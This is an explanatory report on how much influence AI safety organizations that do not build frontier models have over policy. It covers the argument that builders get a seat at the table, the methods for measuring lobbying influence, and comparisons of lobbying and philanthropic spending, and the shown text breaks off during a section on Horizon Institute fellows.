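# How much AI safety organizations without frontier models influence policy

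## What is the claim that those who do not build AI lose their seat at the table?

AI safety is the effort to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, ranging from misuse by criminals to the loss of human control over very capable systems. Much of that effort now goes into the laws, technical standards and international agreements that govern how companies may develop and release AI. People concerned about these harms disagree about whether they should help build the technology. One argument for building it is that governments listen to the companies that make AI and pay little attention to people who only comment on it, so a group that refuses to build gives up its seat at the table.

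The builders are the frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that train frontier models (the most capable AI models of their time, usually trained with very large amounts of computing power). OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Anthropic's founders had led safety, policy and model-building work there before they left, and most versions of the argument have Anthropic in mind. On the other side stand the non-building organizations, which work on AI safety and train no frontier models:

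- Research institutes study how AI might go wrong and what could prevent it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute dates from 2000 and now argues mainly for an international halt; Redwood Research, a younger group, works on ways to control models that may not be trustworthy.
- Evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. METR is a nonprofit. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation belong to governments, and Anthropic submits its models to both before release.
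- Advocacy groups campaign for particular policies. The Future of Life Institute organized the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and Encode, which began as a youth movement, lobbies for state and federal laws.
- Academics such as Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Stuart Russell at Berkeley testify to legislatures and advise governments.
- Funders pay for much of the rest. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has been among the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk since 2015, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile of its co-founder.

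### The argument and its sources

Set out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. Governments will make rules for frontier AI, and the content of those rules matters a great deal for safety.
2. Officials take major industry players more seriously than activists or small groups, because the companies know the technology at first hand, will have to carry out the rules, and bring jobs and investment.
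3. A company keeps that standing only while its models stay near the frontier.
4. Other companies will build frontier models in any case, so an empty seat goes to someone who worries less about safety.
5. A safety-minded lab will use its seat to push for safer policy.

It follows that a safety-minded group should become a major AI developer, unless the harm from adding another competitor to the race outweighs the benefit of having a seat at the table.

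*Anthropic Against Itself*, a late 2025 essay by the policy writer Anton Leicht, develops premises 2 and 3 most fully. Leicht argues that a company has to stay at the frontier to remain relevant to any conversation, particularly if it lacks a tech giant's market value. A frontier lab can then give safety bills political cover. Opponents dismiss many of these bills as attempts to stop AI altogether, which is harder to do when a company that would have to obey the bill supports it. Leicht describes the private reasoning as roughly that a bill Anthropic can live with can't be so toxic. A lab's endorsement also gives a legislator more information than one from an advocacy group that endorses nearly every safety bill, because it is rarer and may have a downside for the lab.

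Leicht also thinks a lab is one of very few actors that can credibly declare a warning shot, a small disaster or near miss that alerts governments to a larger danger. Someone has to trace the harm to AI and convince others of the link. A lab has the usage data and a commercial reason not to raise false alarms.

OpenAI made an early version of the argument in its 2018 Charter, writing that it had to be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient." The stated aim was to be effective at addressing AI's effect on society, and the Charter did not explicitly link this to influence over regulators. In a letter to California's attorney general defending its for-profit conversion, OpenAI (2025) quoted the same sentence but stopped just before the words about advocacy. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI wrote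 that governments, researchers, civil society and the public should shape the future of AI, "not any one company or organization."

Elsewhere the argument tends to supplement other reasons. *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, a post from before March 2023 by someone weighing a job at the company, is almost entirely about research. Its author mentioned policy influence only in the comments, after explaining why Anthropic needs investors' money, adding that the company wants such influence and that a reputation as a major stakeholder helps. It is hard to establish how many people hold the full argument. Within the AI safety community, some have made it, some know it well enough to have objections ready, and others cannot recall hearing it. It seems to circulate more in conversation than in print.

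### What Anthropic says it builds for

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic's central argument for building frontier models is that safety research needs them, although some outsiders think the company exists only to have a seat at the table. Anthropic gave four grounds for its argument. The most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers need to see how methods and problems change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce compelling evidence of it.

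That last reason does involve politics, since Anthropic undertook to "sound the alarm" to the world's institutions if safety proved unsolvable. But sounding an alarm takes evidence and an audience and doesn't require a regular place among the people who draft the rules. The software researcher Andy Matuschak complained in *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the essay, that it left out how the company would relate to governments.

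Anthropic's other well-known reason is the "race to the top," a phrase of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. A lab that proves it can be safe and still compete gives its rivals a reason to copy it, partly because customers and recruits will notice. Holden Karnofsky, the Open Philanthropy co-founder who joined Anthropic in 2025, defended a similar idea in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin. He said that campaigners quickly got companies to pledge to use cage-free eggs, whereas in government many stakeholders fight over every line of a law. He wants labs to develop safety measures cheap enough that competitors will adopt them. Karnofsky thinks that getting AI risk down to a low level requires government policy, but on this reasoning much of a lab's value still comes from what it can change without any law.

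An AI developer's own practices can still become the template for a law, even if officials give the developer no special hearing. When Anthropic proposed a legal transparency requirement for frontier developers, it described the document each company would have to publish as similar to its own Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy is Anthropic's safety framework, the document in which a lab publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them.

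When Anthropic does claim special standing, it bases the claim on its access to information. In March 2026 it launched an institute to study AI's effects on society, with "access to information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess." Two months later, in the institute's research agenda, Anthropic (2026) extended its earlier reasoning about close contact with frontier systems from safety research to research on security, the economy and society. It offered the results to governments to help with their decisions. Anthropic refers to a "front-row seat" on its policy page, but also maintains there that the industry alone should not govern AI.

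The inside knowledge labs gain from building frontier models is a weaker reason to build them than it seems, because labs can share that knowledge with outsiders. Anthropic has itself backed laws that require labs to disclose their safety testing, and government evaluators already examine its models before release. As labs disclose more, inside knowledge becomes a weaker reason to build.

### Three claims that need different evidence

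People who make the argument usually run together an access claim, a weight claim and a counterfactual claim.

The access claim is that officials keep those who do not build AI out of the discussions where they decide policy. Researchers can check much of this against guest lists, witness lists, consultation records and the membership of drafting groups. Important meetings attended only by companies would support the claim, while nonprofit staff who testify, help write bills or chair working groups would count against it. If officials leave out a lab, that shows only that building AI does not guarantee access. TechRepublic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Distances Company From Trump Administration* records that Amodei was absent when tech executives friendly to President Trump dined at the White House in September 2025. By December he was in Washington trying to mend relations, according to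 Jones (2025), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*.

The weight claim is that officials hear organizations that do not build AI but give their views less weight than those of labs. The useful cases for testing this are those in which the two groups wanted different things, since a law that both wanted provides very little evidence. Preference attainment, which is how close a policy's final form comes to what an actor asked for, is a more useful measure than attendance, which does not show how much weight an actor's views received. The claim gains support if contested laws keep ending up near the labs' position, and loses support if legislatures pass strong rules over the labs' objections.

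Even if labs clearly had more influence on policy, their models might not be the reason. Labs also have money, and if that is what sways officials, a rich enough donor could buy the same influence without training a model. A lab's influence may also depend on what it asks for. Leicht argued that Anthropic's support for transparency rules counts as an industry endorsement only while the company does not go too far beyond what the rest of the industry supports. In his judgment, its attempt at a compromise on SB 1047, a California safety bill, failed, and SB 53, a later California transparency law that it supported, would probably have passed anyway. If he is right, a safety-minded lab has the most influence over measures that are likely to pass without its help.

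Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, gives evidence both for and against the claim. He writes that for years it was hard to convince most policymakers that anything beyond a hands-off approach made sense, and he counts Anthropic among the "safety advocates" who therefore asked only for modest measures such as transparency laws. So a frontier lab had a seat at the table but for a long time could not persuade them. In his account, evidence from recent models made the risks undeniable, above all the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find security flaws in software. A reader who accepts this account could conclude both that evidence matters more than status and that labs produce the evidence.

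The counterfactual claim is that a given developer would do less good for policy by abstaining than by building. This is the version that bears on an actual decision, but nobody can observe both outcomes. Karnofsky told Wiblin that if Anthropic dropped out, its rivals would be delighted, since they would have a better chance of winning and of hiring people who want to be at the frontier. If everyone who shares his fears kept away from AI companies, he expects progress would slow a little and the world would be worse off on balance. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and is "not exactly a neutral party," and he granted that nonprofits can offer a neutrality that he could not. However, he mostly describes the effect on the race, which leaves open how much a departing lab's staff could do for policy from outside.

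The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), listed things that frontier labs are unusually well placed to do, including advocating for the right regulations and sharing what they know with decision-makers. A world without Anthropic seems worse to him, but he warns that the comparison has to include what all of its current staff might be doing instead. Akash, a writer on the forum LessWrong, has urged people at labs to consider quitting for government and policy work.

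The most direct evidence would come from people or organizations that could help build frontier models but decline or stop. If officials lost interest in them, that would support the counterfactual claim. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) and Fortune (2026) reported that when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quit with a public warning in September 2026, lawmakers of both parties responded within about two days, although some of that attention surely came from the job he was leaving.

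Long-standing nonprofits cannot stand in for such people, because most of them lacked the capital, computing power and engineers to become labs. Their record is a direct test of the access and weight claims, since they do not build AI and one can look up whether officials met with them and what resulted. But it is weak evidence of what a group that could raise billions of dollars would have achieved as a nonprofit. It may understate that, because the founders of Anthropic would have made an unusually well-connected think tank. It may also overstate it, because a sympathetic lab sometimes gave the nonprofits' bills political cover, and they might have won less without that lab.

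### Whose purposes the seat serves

Critics object most strongly to premise 5, that a safety-minded lab will use its seat for safety. They argue that training frontier models takes more money than philanthropy is likely to supply, so a lab needs investors and suppliers of computing power, who can take their business elsewhere. To keep them, even a lab with sincere founders has to act much like any company that maximizes profit. Because outside rules threaten profit, the lab has reason to oppose them or, where they look unavoidable, to steer them towards requirements that it already meets and smaller competitors do not. If it succeeds, the result is regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry shapes rules for its own benefit and against the public interest.

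This can happen without anyone on the policy team being dishonest. Executives decide which proposals go out, and employees who hold shares and like their work learn which ones are not worth raising. The critics also think a lab with a reputation for safety can do more damage than an ordinary lobbyist, because officials and safety advocates examine its suggestions less closely and because it hires policy experts whom governments and nonprofits could have used. They can fully accept that building AI gives a lab more influence over policy and still object, because more influence makes matters worse if the lab uses it to serve investors.

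The critics' favorite example is OpenAI, the company that wrote the Charter. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit. A mission statement is only wording, though, and lobbying records would support the critics' case better. Amodei has conceded part of the point about power, telling an interviewer that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making these decisions (Fortune, 2025).

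In the labs' defense, profit and safety often align because customers want reliable products, and labs do sometimes ask for binding rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, committed OpenAI to working with Congress on mandatory national safety requirements. A company may want a single national rulebook out of conviction or because it expects to comply easily. Its response to a rule that would hurt it more than its rivals, or stop it from building, would show which motive was stronger. Carlsmith, who thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, is wary of any account of its value that depends on serious commercial sacrifice. He can imagine a time when the company should leave the AI race and turn to advocacy or to safety research that it gives away, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

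## How can anyone tell who influenced a policy?

An actor has influenced a policy if the policy would have been different without that actor. Researchers can't observe what would have happened in the actor's absence, so they have to infer influence from what they can observe, as *Measuring lobbying success spatially* (Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall, 2014) acknowledges. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) groups the methods for doing this into three types: comparing the final policy with what each group wanted, tracing how the policy came about, and asking people who were there.

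### Three methods

Preference attainment is the easiest to put into numbers. A researcher picks one provision, places every actor's preferred version of it on a scale, marks the version that became law, and computes:

attainment = 1 − |outcome − ideal| / range

Here the ideal is the actor's preferred version, the outcome is what became law, and the range is the distance between the two ends of the scale. An actor that got exactly what it wanted scores 1, and an actor at the opposite end of the scale from the outcome scores 0. The method uses public documents, so a researcher can repeat it for hundreds of provisions. The researcher also doesn't need to know whether the lobbying took place in a public hearing or in private, since any effect should show in the final text.

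Process tracing means following a provision from draft to draft and looking for the cause of each change. Researchers use drafts, letters, meeting records and interviews to find out who proposed the new wording and how the drafters responded. Dür's example is Maria Green Cowles's study of the part a business group, the European Round Table of Industrialists, played in passing the Single European Act. Cowles relied on the group's access to key decision-makers, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing of its activities.

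A researcher who knows a case this well can weigh rival explanations, but the records usually have gaps. If nobody kept a note of a phone call, a researcher can easily conclude that nobody called. Interviews are a poor substitute because lobbyists like to take credit and officials like to say they decided independently. Researchers also disagree about how much effect on a policy counts as influence. In one case Dür describes, oil companies vehemently opposed a European compensation fund for oil spills and helped to prevent it. The researcher who studied the case still judged them not particularly influential, because they had affected only technical questions.

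Software can now do some of the tracing. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark built from US rulemaking records, used a language model to compare each of 1,000 public comments with the proposed and final versions of a provision. In 13.8 percent of cases, the final rule contained phrasing from the comment that was not in the proposal. In another 15.8 percent, the agency addressed the concern in its own words, and in 35.4 percent it rejected the suggestion. Shared phrasing can help identify who influenced a rule, but several commenters may have submitted the same phrase.

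The remaining method is to survey insiders about who has influence. Surveys are cheap, and the answers can cover every channel of influence, including those that leave no documents. But the answers only reflect perceptions. Dür found that nongovernmental organizations complained of having little say over European trade policy compared with business, while business lobbyists complained of the power of nongovernmental organizations. Outside experts may just repeat the common belief that big companies are powerful.

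*Lobbying Influence* (Oeri, Rinscheid and Kachi, 2021) tested how far the methods agree, using a survey of 312 organizations involved in Swiss energy policy. Organizations with larger political budgets rated themselves as more influential, and others agreed, but their preference attainment was lower. These organizations may pursue goals that are harder to win, or people may assume that money buys influence. Either way, a survey in which officials call frontier labs powerful would be weak evidence that the labs get what they want.

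### A worked example

Suppose a state legislature is setting the maximum fine for an AI developer that conceals a serious safety incident. Current law imposes no fine, and proposals range from zero to $10 million. A frontier lab asks for $2 million, a nonprofit asks for $10 million, and the bill's sponsor wants $6 million. The legislature passes the bill with a maximum fine of $5 million.

| Actor | Asked for | Attainment | Gain over no law |
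|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | $2 million | 1 − 3/10 = 0.7 | 2 − 3 = −$1 million |
| Nonprofit | $10 million | 1 − 5/10 = 0.5 | 10 − 5 = +$5 million |
| Legislator | $6 million | 1 − 1/10 = 0.9 | 6 − 1 = +$5 million |

The lab did better than the nonprofit on attainment, but the nonprofit did better on the measure in the last column, which comes from *Interest group success in the European Union* (Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, 2015). That measure is the distance between an actor's ideal and what would happen if no law passed, minus the distance between its ideal and the actual outcome. Compared with no law, the law moved the fine $5 million closer to the nonprofit's ideal and $1 million further from the lab's.

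The same reversal occurs in real data. Dür and his co-authors asked European Commission officials where interest groups stood on 112 disputed issues in 70 legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010. The typical business group was closer to the final outcome than the typical citizen group, but citizen groups had gained more. Compared with no new law, the outcome was better for 65 percent of citizen groups and worse for 12 percent, while it was better for 39 percent of business groups and worse for 44 percent. The business disadvantage disappeared on issues with little conflict. The data begin when the Commission makes a proposal, so they exclude anything business had already kept off the agenda.

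The table also doesn't show why the fine was $5 million. Perhaps the legislator's staff copied the number from an older law on data breaches before either group had called. In that case, neither the lab nor the nonprofit had any influence, and their scores are coincidental. A second nonprofit that wanted exactly $5 million and never contacted anyone would score a perfect 1. The first problem in measuring influence is that a group can get what it wants without having caused it. Little is known about how often that happens, according to *Structural lobbying power?* (2026), because most studies cover only issues on which a group lobbied.

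However, getting what one wants without lobbying isn't always luck. If the legislator kept the fine low for fear that the lab would move its offices to another state, the lab influenced the bill without lobbying. Political scientists call this structural power. It matters for AI because one premise of the case for building frontier models is that officials listen to companies that bring jobs and investment. Attainment scores can reflect structural power, but a researcher tracing the process may find no letter or meeting that shows it.

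The second problem is that an inflated opening demand lowers a group's score. If the nonprofit would have been happy with $6 million but asked for $10 million to leave room for bargaining, its true attainment is 0.9, not 0.5. If the lab also accepted $2 million in public to look responsible while privately wanting no fine, its true attainment is 0.5 instead of 0.7, and the nonprofit now ranks above the lab.

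There is some evidence of such gaps in AI policy. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, compared the written submissions of 348 participants in a European Commission consultation on AI regulation with the same participants' answers to a questionnaire. A language model scored each text for concern about safety, rights and explainability. The scores correlated only weakly with the questionnaire answers (0.03 to 0.18). Business associations expressed more concern about AI's risks in their public texts than in the questionnaire. Part of the mismatch may come from the scoring, because a text can discuss a risk prominently without its author being very worried about it. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that a lab's public letters reflect its real preferences.

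The third trap is that blocking a bill leaves little trace. If the lab persuades a committee chair to let the bill die, the fine stays at zero and the lab gets everything it privately wanted, but the bill never appears in a study of enacted laws. If the lab talks the legislator out of introducing the bill, there may not even be a draft. Partial blocking is also easy to miss. If the legislature had been heading for an $8 million fine until the lab objected, lobbying would have saved the lab $3 million, but the table shows only a loss.

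Influence is also hard to measure because bills have many provisions, and groups care about some far more than others. A lab that loses on four minor clauses but wins on the one that could have delayed its next model has done well, even though an average across the five would make it look weak. An official can also keep a rule's title and purpose while removing most of what it requires. In *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, Leahey argues for tracking each requirement placed on regulated companies instead of the document as a whole.

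### What researchers have found about lobbying in general

Much of the American evidence comes from federal rulemaking. Before a US agency issues a regulation, it usually has to publish a draft, invite written comments from anyone, and consider them. Researchers can then compare the draft, the changes commenters requested, and the final rule.

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only business commenters influenced the content of the final rules, and they had more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments. Some earlier studies had found little sign of such an advantage. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined more than 1,500 regulations reviewed by the White House budget office. Rules were more likely to change during review when only business groups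 lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

These results give the weight claim some support, since they suggest that officials hear from everyone but are influenced more by businesses. This may be partly because companies have direct experience of complying with rules and lawyers who can challenge them in court.

An official's acknowledgment of a nonprofit's comment is also poor evidence that the comment influenced policy. *Hearing, Not Heeding* (Love, 2026) studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, according to a summary in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). About two-thirds of the agencies' citations of public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. According to Love, they were building a record that would hold up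 in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

Even when officials make a change, it may be small. *When Will They Listen?*, an analysis of economically important rules, found that agencies changed something on 42 percent of the issues commenters raised. They acted on more than half of the requests for clearer language but on a much smaller share of the requests for substantive changes.

Outside rulemaking, the link between resources and results looks weaker. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) examined 98 issues that people were lobbying on in Washington, using interviews with more than 300 lobbyists, advocates and officials and four years of follow-up. Sixty percent of the campaigns failed to change policy, and differences in resources explained less than five percent of the difference between success and failure.

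Baumgartner mainly attributes the weak correlation between lobbying spending and results to the strength of the status quo. Defenders of existing policy often don't need to do anything, because most proposals fail anyway. Existing policy also already reflects earlier victories by the wealthy. Baumgartner said of them in Pacific Standard's *K Street and the Status Quo*, "If they really wanted something, they probably already have it." The wealthy can therefore have a good deal of accumulated power even if this year's spending correlates only weakly with this year's results.

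Money may also matter in ways that total spending doesn't show. A Cato Institute review of the book notes that money secures a place in Washington policy debates even when it doesn't bring victory, and that the concerns of the poor barely reach the agenda. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests that a few entrenched groups at the top affect which policies pass, even though total spending on the two sides of an issue tends to cancel out.

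The strength of the status quo complicates comparing the influence of labs and nonprofits on frontier AI policy. A group that wants a first safety law has to get it through a legislature that passes few of the bills it considers, while a company that wants no law only has to wait. When a nonprofit's bill fails, the reason may be that most bills fail, and the same bill might have failed with a lab as its main advocate. The European Union is partly different. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall argue that the Commission usually proposes a law only when it expects the law to pass, so those who want change tend to have the advantage there.

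### What studies of AI policy add

Tran and colleagues at the University of Washington asked who supplies US officials with evidence about AI. They collected 40 federal dockets, the public files that agencies open for a proposed rule or a request for information. After dropping very short comments and copies from mass campaigns, they had 2,664 left. They used a language model to extract the citations, then compared types of commenter while holding comment length constant.

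A business comment of typical length had about four citations. Comments of the same length from civil society organizations had 2.32 times as many, and those from universities had 2.40 times as many. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate businesses did. Trade associations, which often represent the same companies, cited 1.67 times as many sources as individual businesses and relied more on law and government documents.

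In the formal record, at least, organizations that don't build frontier models supplied more documented evidence per page than the companies that do. This counts against one popular account of corporate power, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. The evidence may well help these organizations, since a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, cited by Tran and colleagues, found that the officials valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

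But an organization can supply evidence without influencing policy. Many of the 40 dockets never led to a regulation, so Tran and colleagues had no outcome they could use to test whether the citations changed anything. An agency can read a well-sourced comment and still do what it had planned, and Love's results suggest that this happens often. A low citation count also doesn't mean that a company has little to offer. An engineer's account of how a lab tests its own models may have no published source to cite, and a company whose executives meet officials in person has less need to write a long comment. Tran and colleagues point out that industry has a large advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony.

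Taking part in a consultation is even weaker evidence of influence. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) counted who answered a 2024 US request for comment on AI models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Of 326 comments, 241 came from individuals, 39 from firms and trade associations, and 42 from nonprofits, universities and research groups. Anyone could comment, but across this and similar consultations in Australia and Colombia, Aaronson and Moreno saw little sign that officials responded to what they heard.

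For the channels that leave less of a public record, the fullest guide is by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The older theory of regulatory capture, which the economist George Stigler made famous, concentrated on established companies that seek strict rules to keep out competitors. Wei and colleagues also count weak rules, selective enforcement and the absence of any rules, if industry brought them about. They list 15 mechanisms, which fall into five groups:

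- Companies deal with officials directly, by lobbying and testifying or by obstructing procedure, for example by stalling a standards committee.
- They change officials' incentives through donations and gifts, private threats, and the revolving door, in which people move between industry and government jobs.
- They shape what officials know by setting the agenda, by withholding or selectively releasing information, and by sending more of it than anyone can process.
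- They benefit when officials see industry people as part of their own group, know them socially, or look up to them.
- They work through others, including academics, journalists, the general public, and private bodies that audit companies or set standards.

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts from academia, government and civil society about how AI companies influence policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, 13 direct advocacy, 10 influence over academics, and nine information management. The interviews, a form of the reputation method, help identify where to look for influence, but they can't establish how often these mechanisms work. People outside industry may also have their own reasons to think industry is powerful.

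Few of the 15 mechanisms require a frontier model. Information management can require one, since a lab may hold test results that nobody else has. Agenda-setting partly depends on one because a lab's way of testing can become the default, and status partly does because officials may admire people who build impressive systems. Most of the rest take money, staff or contacts, so a well-funded nonprofit can also lobby, pay for research and hire former officials.

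Later research has refined the list more than it has measured the effects. Tran and colleagues cite Birhane and colleagues (2026), who add that capture can work through how evidence is produced and framed, and Yew and Judge (2025), who argue that technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favor companies. If so, a lab's safety expertise could weaken the rules. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone allow companies to capture regulators through information. They also saw some risk outside industry. More than half of all citations to commenters' own work came from 38 commenters, which included nonprofits and universities as well as companies.

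Capture is harder to prove than influence because it also requires a judgment about the public interest. Two people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can agree on who changed a bill and still disagree about whether industry captured it. Drawing on the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, Tran and colleagues note that a law isn't captured just because it suits a company.

### What would count as evidence of influence

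Dür thinks that process tracing tends to underestimate influence and preference attainment tends to overestimate it, and recommends combining the two methods. For laws on frontier AI, that means starting with individual provisions on which labs and organizations without frontier models disagreed. Researchers should take each side's position from a document written before the bargaining began, then compare the final text with both earlier drafts and having no law. They should include bills that failed or were vetoed as well as those that passed.

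Even when a policy closely matches what a group wanted, showing influence requires evidence that the group helped cause the result. The best evidence is a dated draft, an amendment, or an account from the official who made the change, especially if that account is awkward for the official. A group's own claim of success is much weaker evidence, and an opponent's complaint that the group won is somewhat stronger than the group's claim. Researchers also have to check other explanations, including public opinion and what the policy's sponsor already intended.

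Suppose a draft set the invented fine at $8 million, the lab wrote to object, and the next draft set it at $5 million with a staff note citing the letter. That would be good evidence that the lab influenced the bill. Without the note, the timing would still make influence likely. Someone who had only the final law and the lab's request could tell that the lab came within $3 million of what it asked for, but not whether it made any difference.

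## How do the two sides compare in money and people, and what did the money achieve?

If labs get more of what they want than safety groups do, the reason may be their money and staff rather than their models. American disclosure rules make it possible to compare what each side spends on lobbying and elections.

### Lobbying

Organizations that lobby the US federal government have to report their spending every quarter. OpenAI spent nearly $3 million in 2025, up almost 70 percent from 2024, and Anthropic spent $3.1 million, up more than 330 percent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. Both companies are new to lobbying. OpenAI hired its first in-house lobbyist in 2023 and spent $380,000 on lobbying that year, according to *AI’s Lobbying Surge and Public Safety* by the Center for AI Policy, a safety group that lobbied Congress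 and has since closed.

Large technology companies spend much more on lobbying. The political reform group Issue One counted $71 million in 2025 for eight companies, including OpenAI but not Anthropic. Meta spent the most, $26.29 million, according to Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*. Raw Story gives Issue One's figures for Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company.

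The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is one of the main safety groups that lobby. Its sister nonprofit was behind a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* puts the fund's 2025 lobbying spending at about $420,000, with $310,000 spent in-house and $110,000 paid to an outside firm. The true total may be only $310,000, since an organization's own report normally includes what it pays outside firms. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about seven times the higher figure.

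| Organization | Federal lobbying, 2025 | Multiple of the Action Fund's spending |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29 million | 63 |
| Alphabet | $16.62 million | 40 |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | 24 |
| Nvidia | almost $5 million | 12 |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | 7 |
| OpenAI | nearly $3 million | 7 |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | about $0.42 million | 1 |

The table exaggerates the gap on AI because companies report their lobbying on all subjects as one total. Meta's total, for example, includes lobbying about children's online safety. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* gives a narrower figure, reporting that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025.

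The two sides are just as unequal in people. *Generative Influence*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), found that 3,570 people lobbied on AI at least once in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Many had several clients. If each lobbyist is counted once per client, companies and their trade groups had 5,016 lobbyists, including 91 for the US Chamber of Commerce, and everyone else had 1,094, or 18 percent of the total. AI safety groups make up only part of that 18 percent, which also includes unions and universities.

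Lobbying spending has kept growing. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, a record for each company, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). For the second quarter, Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) lists $1.97 million for Anthropic, $1.2 million for OpenAI and nearly $6 million for Meta. The six companies in the table paid for 324 lobbyists that quarter, about three for every five members of Congress, and Alphabet paid for 111 of them.

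Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). POGO, a government watchdog, seems to count more broadly than Issue One. Its growth rate implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, while Issue One's figures add up to $4.4 million.

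It is hard to say how much each side spends because some of Anthropic's lobbying may count as lobbying for safety. In the second quarter, its lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and White House officials to discuss subjects that included AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). If even a fifth of Anthropic's lobbying counts as lobbying for safety, it spends more on that cause than the Action Fund does.

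Safety groups hire the same kind of people as the companies do. ProPublica's *Lobbying by AMERICANS FOR RESPONSIBLE INNOVATION* lists Douglass Calidas, a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, as a lobbyist for that nonprofit. An experienced lobbyist can get meetings for a group that has no frontier model, but a small group can afford only a few such lobbyists.

Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that the surge in mostly corporate lobbying "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI." Their evidence is the number of lobbyists and Congress's failure to pass any meaningful AI regulation by early 2026. That isn't enough to show that the lobbyists caused the failure, because most bills fail anyway, and Baumgartner and colleagues found that budgets explained little of who won.

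### What philanthropy pays for

Safety groups lobby so little partly because most of their funding goes to groups organized as charities, which under US tax law may do only limited lobbying and may not support candidates. 501(c)(4) nonprofits may lobby without limit, but gifts to them aren't tax-deductible, and many foundations avoid funding them. A safety group can therefore have a large research budget and very little to spend on lobbying.

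Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to a 2023 Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, it gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology $55 million before the center's 2019 launch and $42 million in 2021. It also gave the RAND Corporation, a large research institute, $15.5 million in spring 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity.

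Technical research receives large sums too. In 2025 Coefficient Giving granted about $36.6 million to Redwood Research and nearly $40 million to MATS, a fellowship that trains safety researchers. Each grant was larger than the amount Meta spent on federal lobbying that year.

Grants to policy institutes can lead to meetings and testimony. In April 2023, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott wrote that he had shared a plan to license advanced AI with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He testified to a Senate panel that September, and Senator Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul." RAND told Politico that the funding had no bearing on its recommendations.

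Alstott reached dozens of offices and alarmed a senator without building a frontier model, which is evidence against the claim about access. But Congress did not adopt licensing, so his case doesn't weaken the claim about weight.

### The dispute over Horizon's fellows

Open Philanthropy also paid to place experts inside government. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a new nonprofit. A fellow works in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank, and Horizon pays the salary. A 1970 law permits this arrangement, which appeals to offices with few technically trained staff.

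By late 2023, Politico had counted more than a dozen AI fellows. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who led the work on AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing a licensing regime. His fellow had come directly from OpenAI. The Senate Commerce Committee later hired its fellow full-time.

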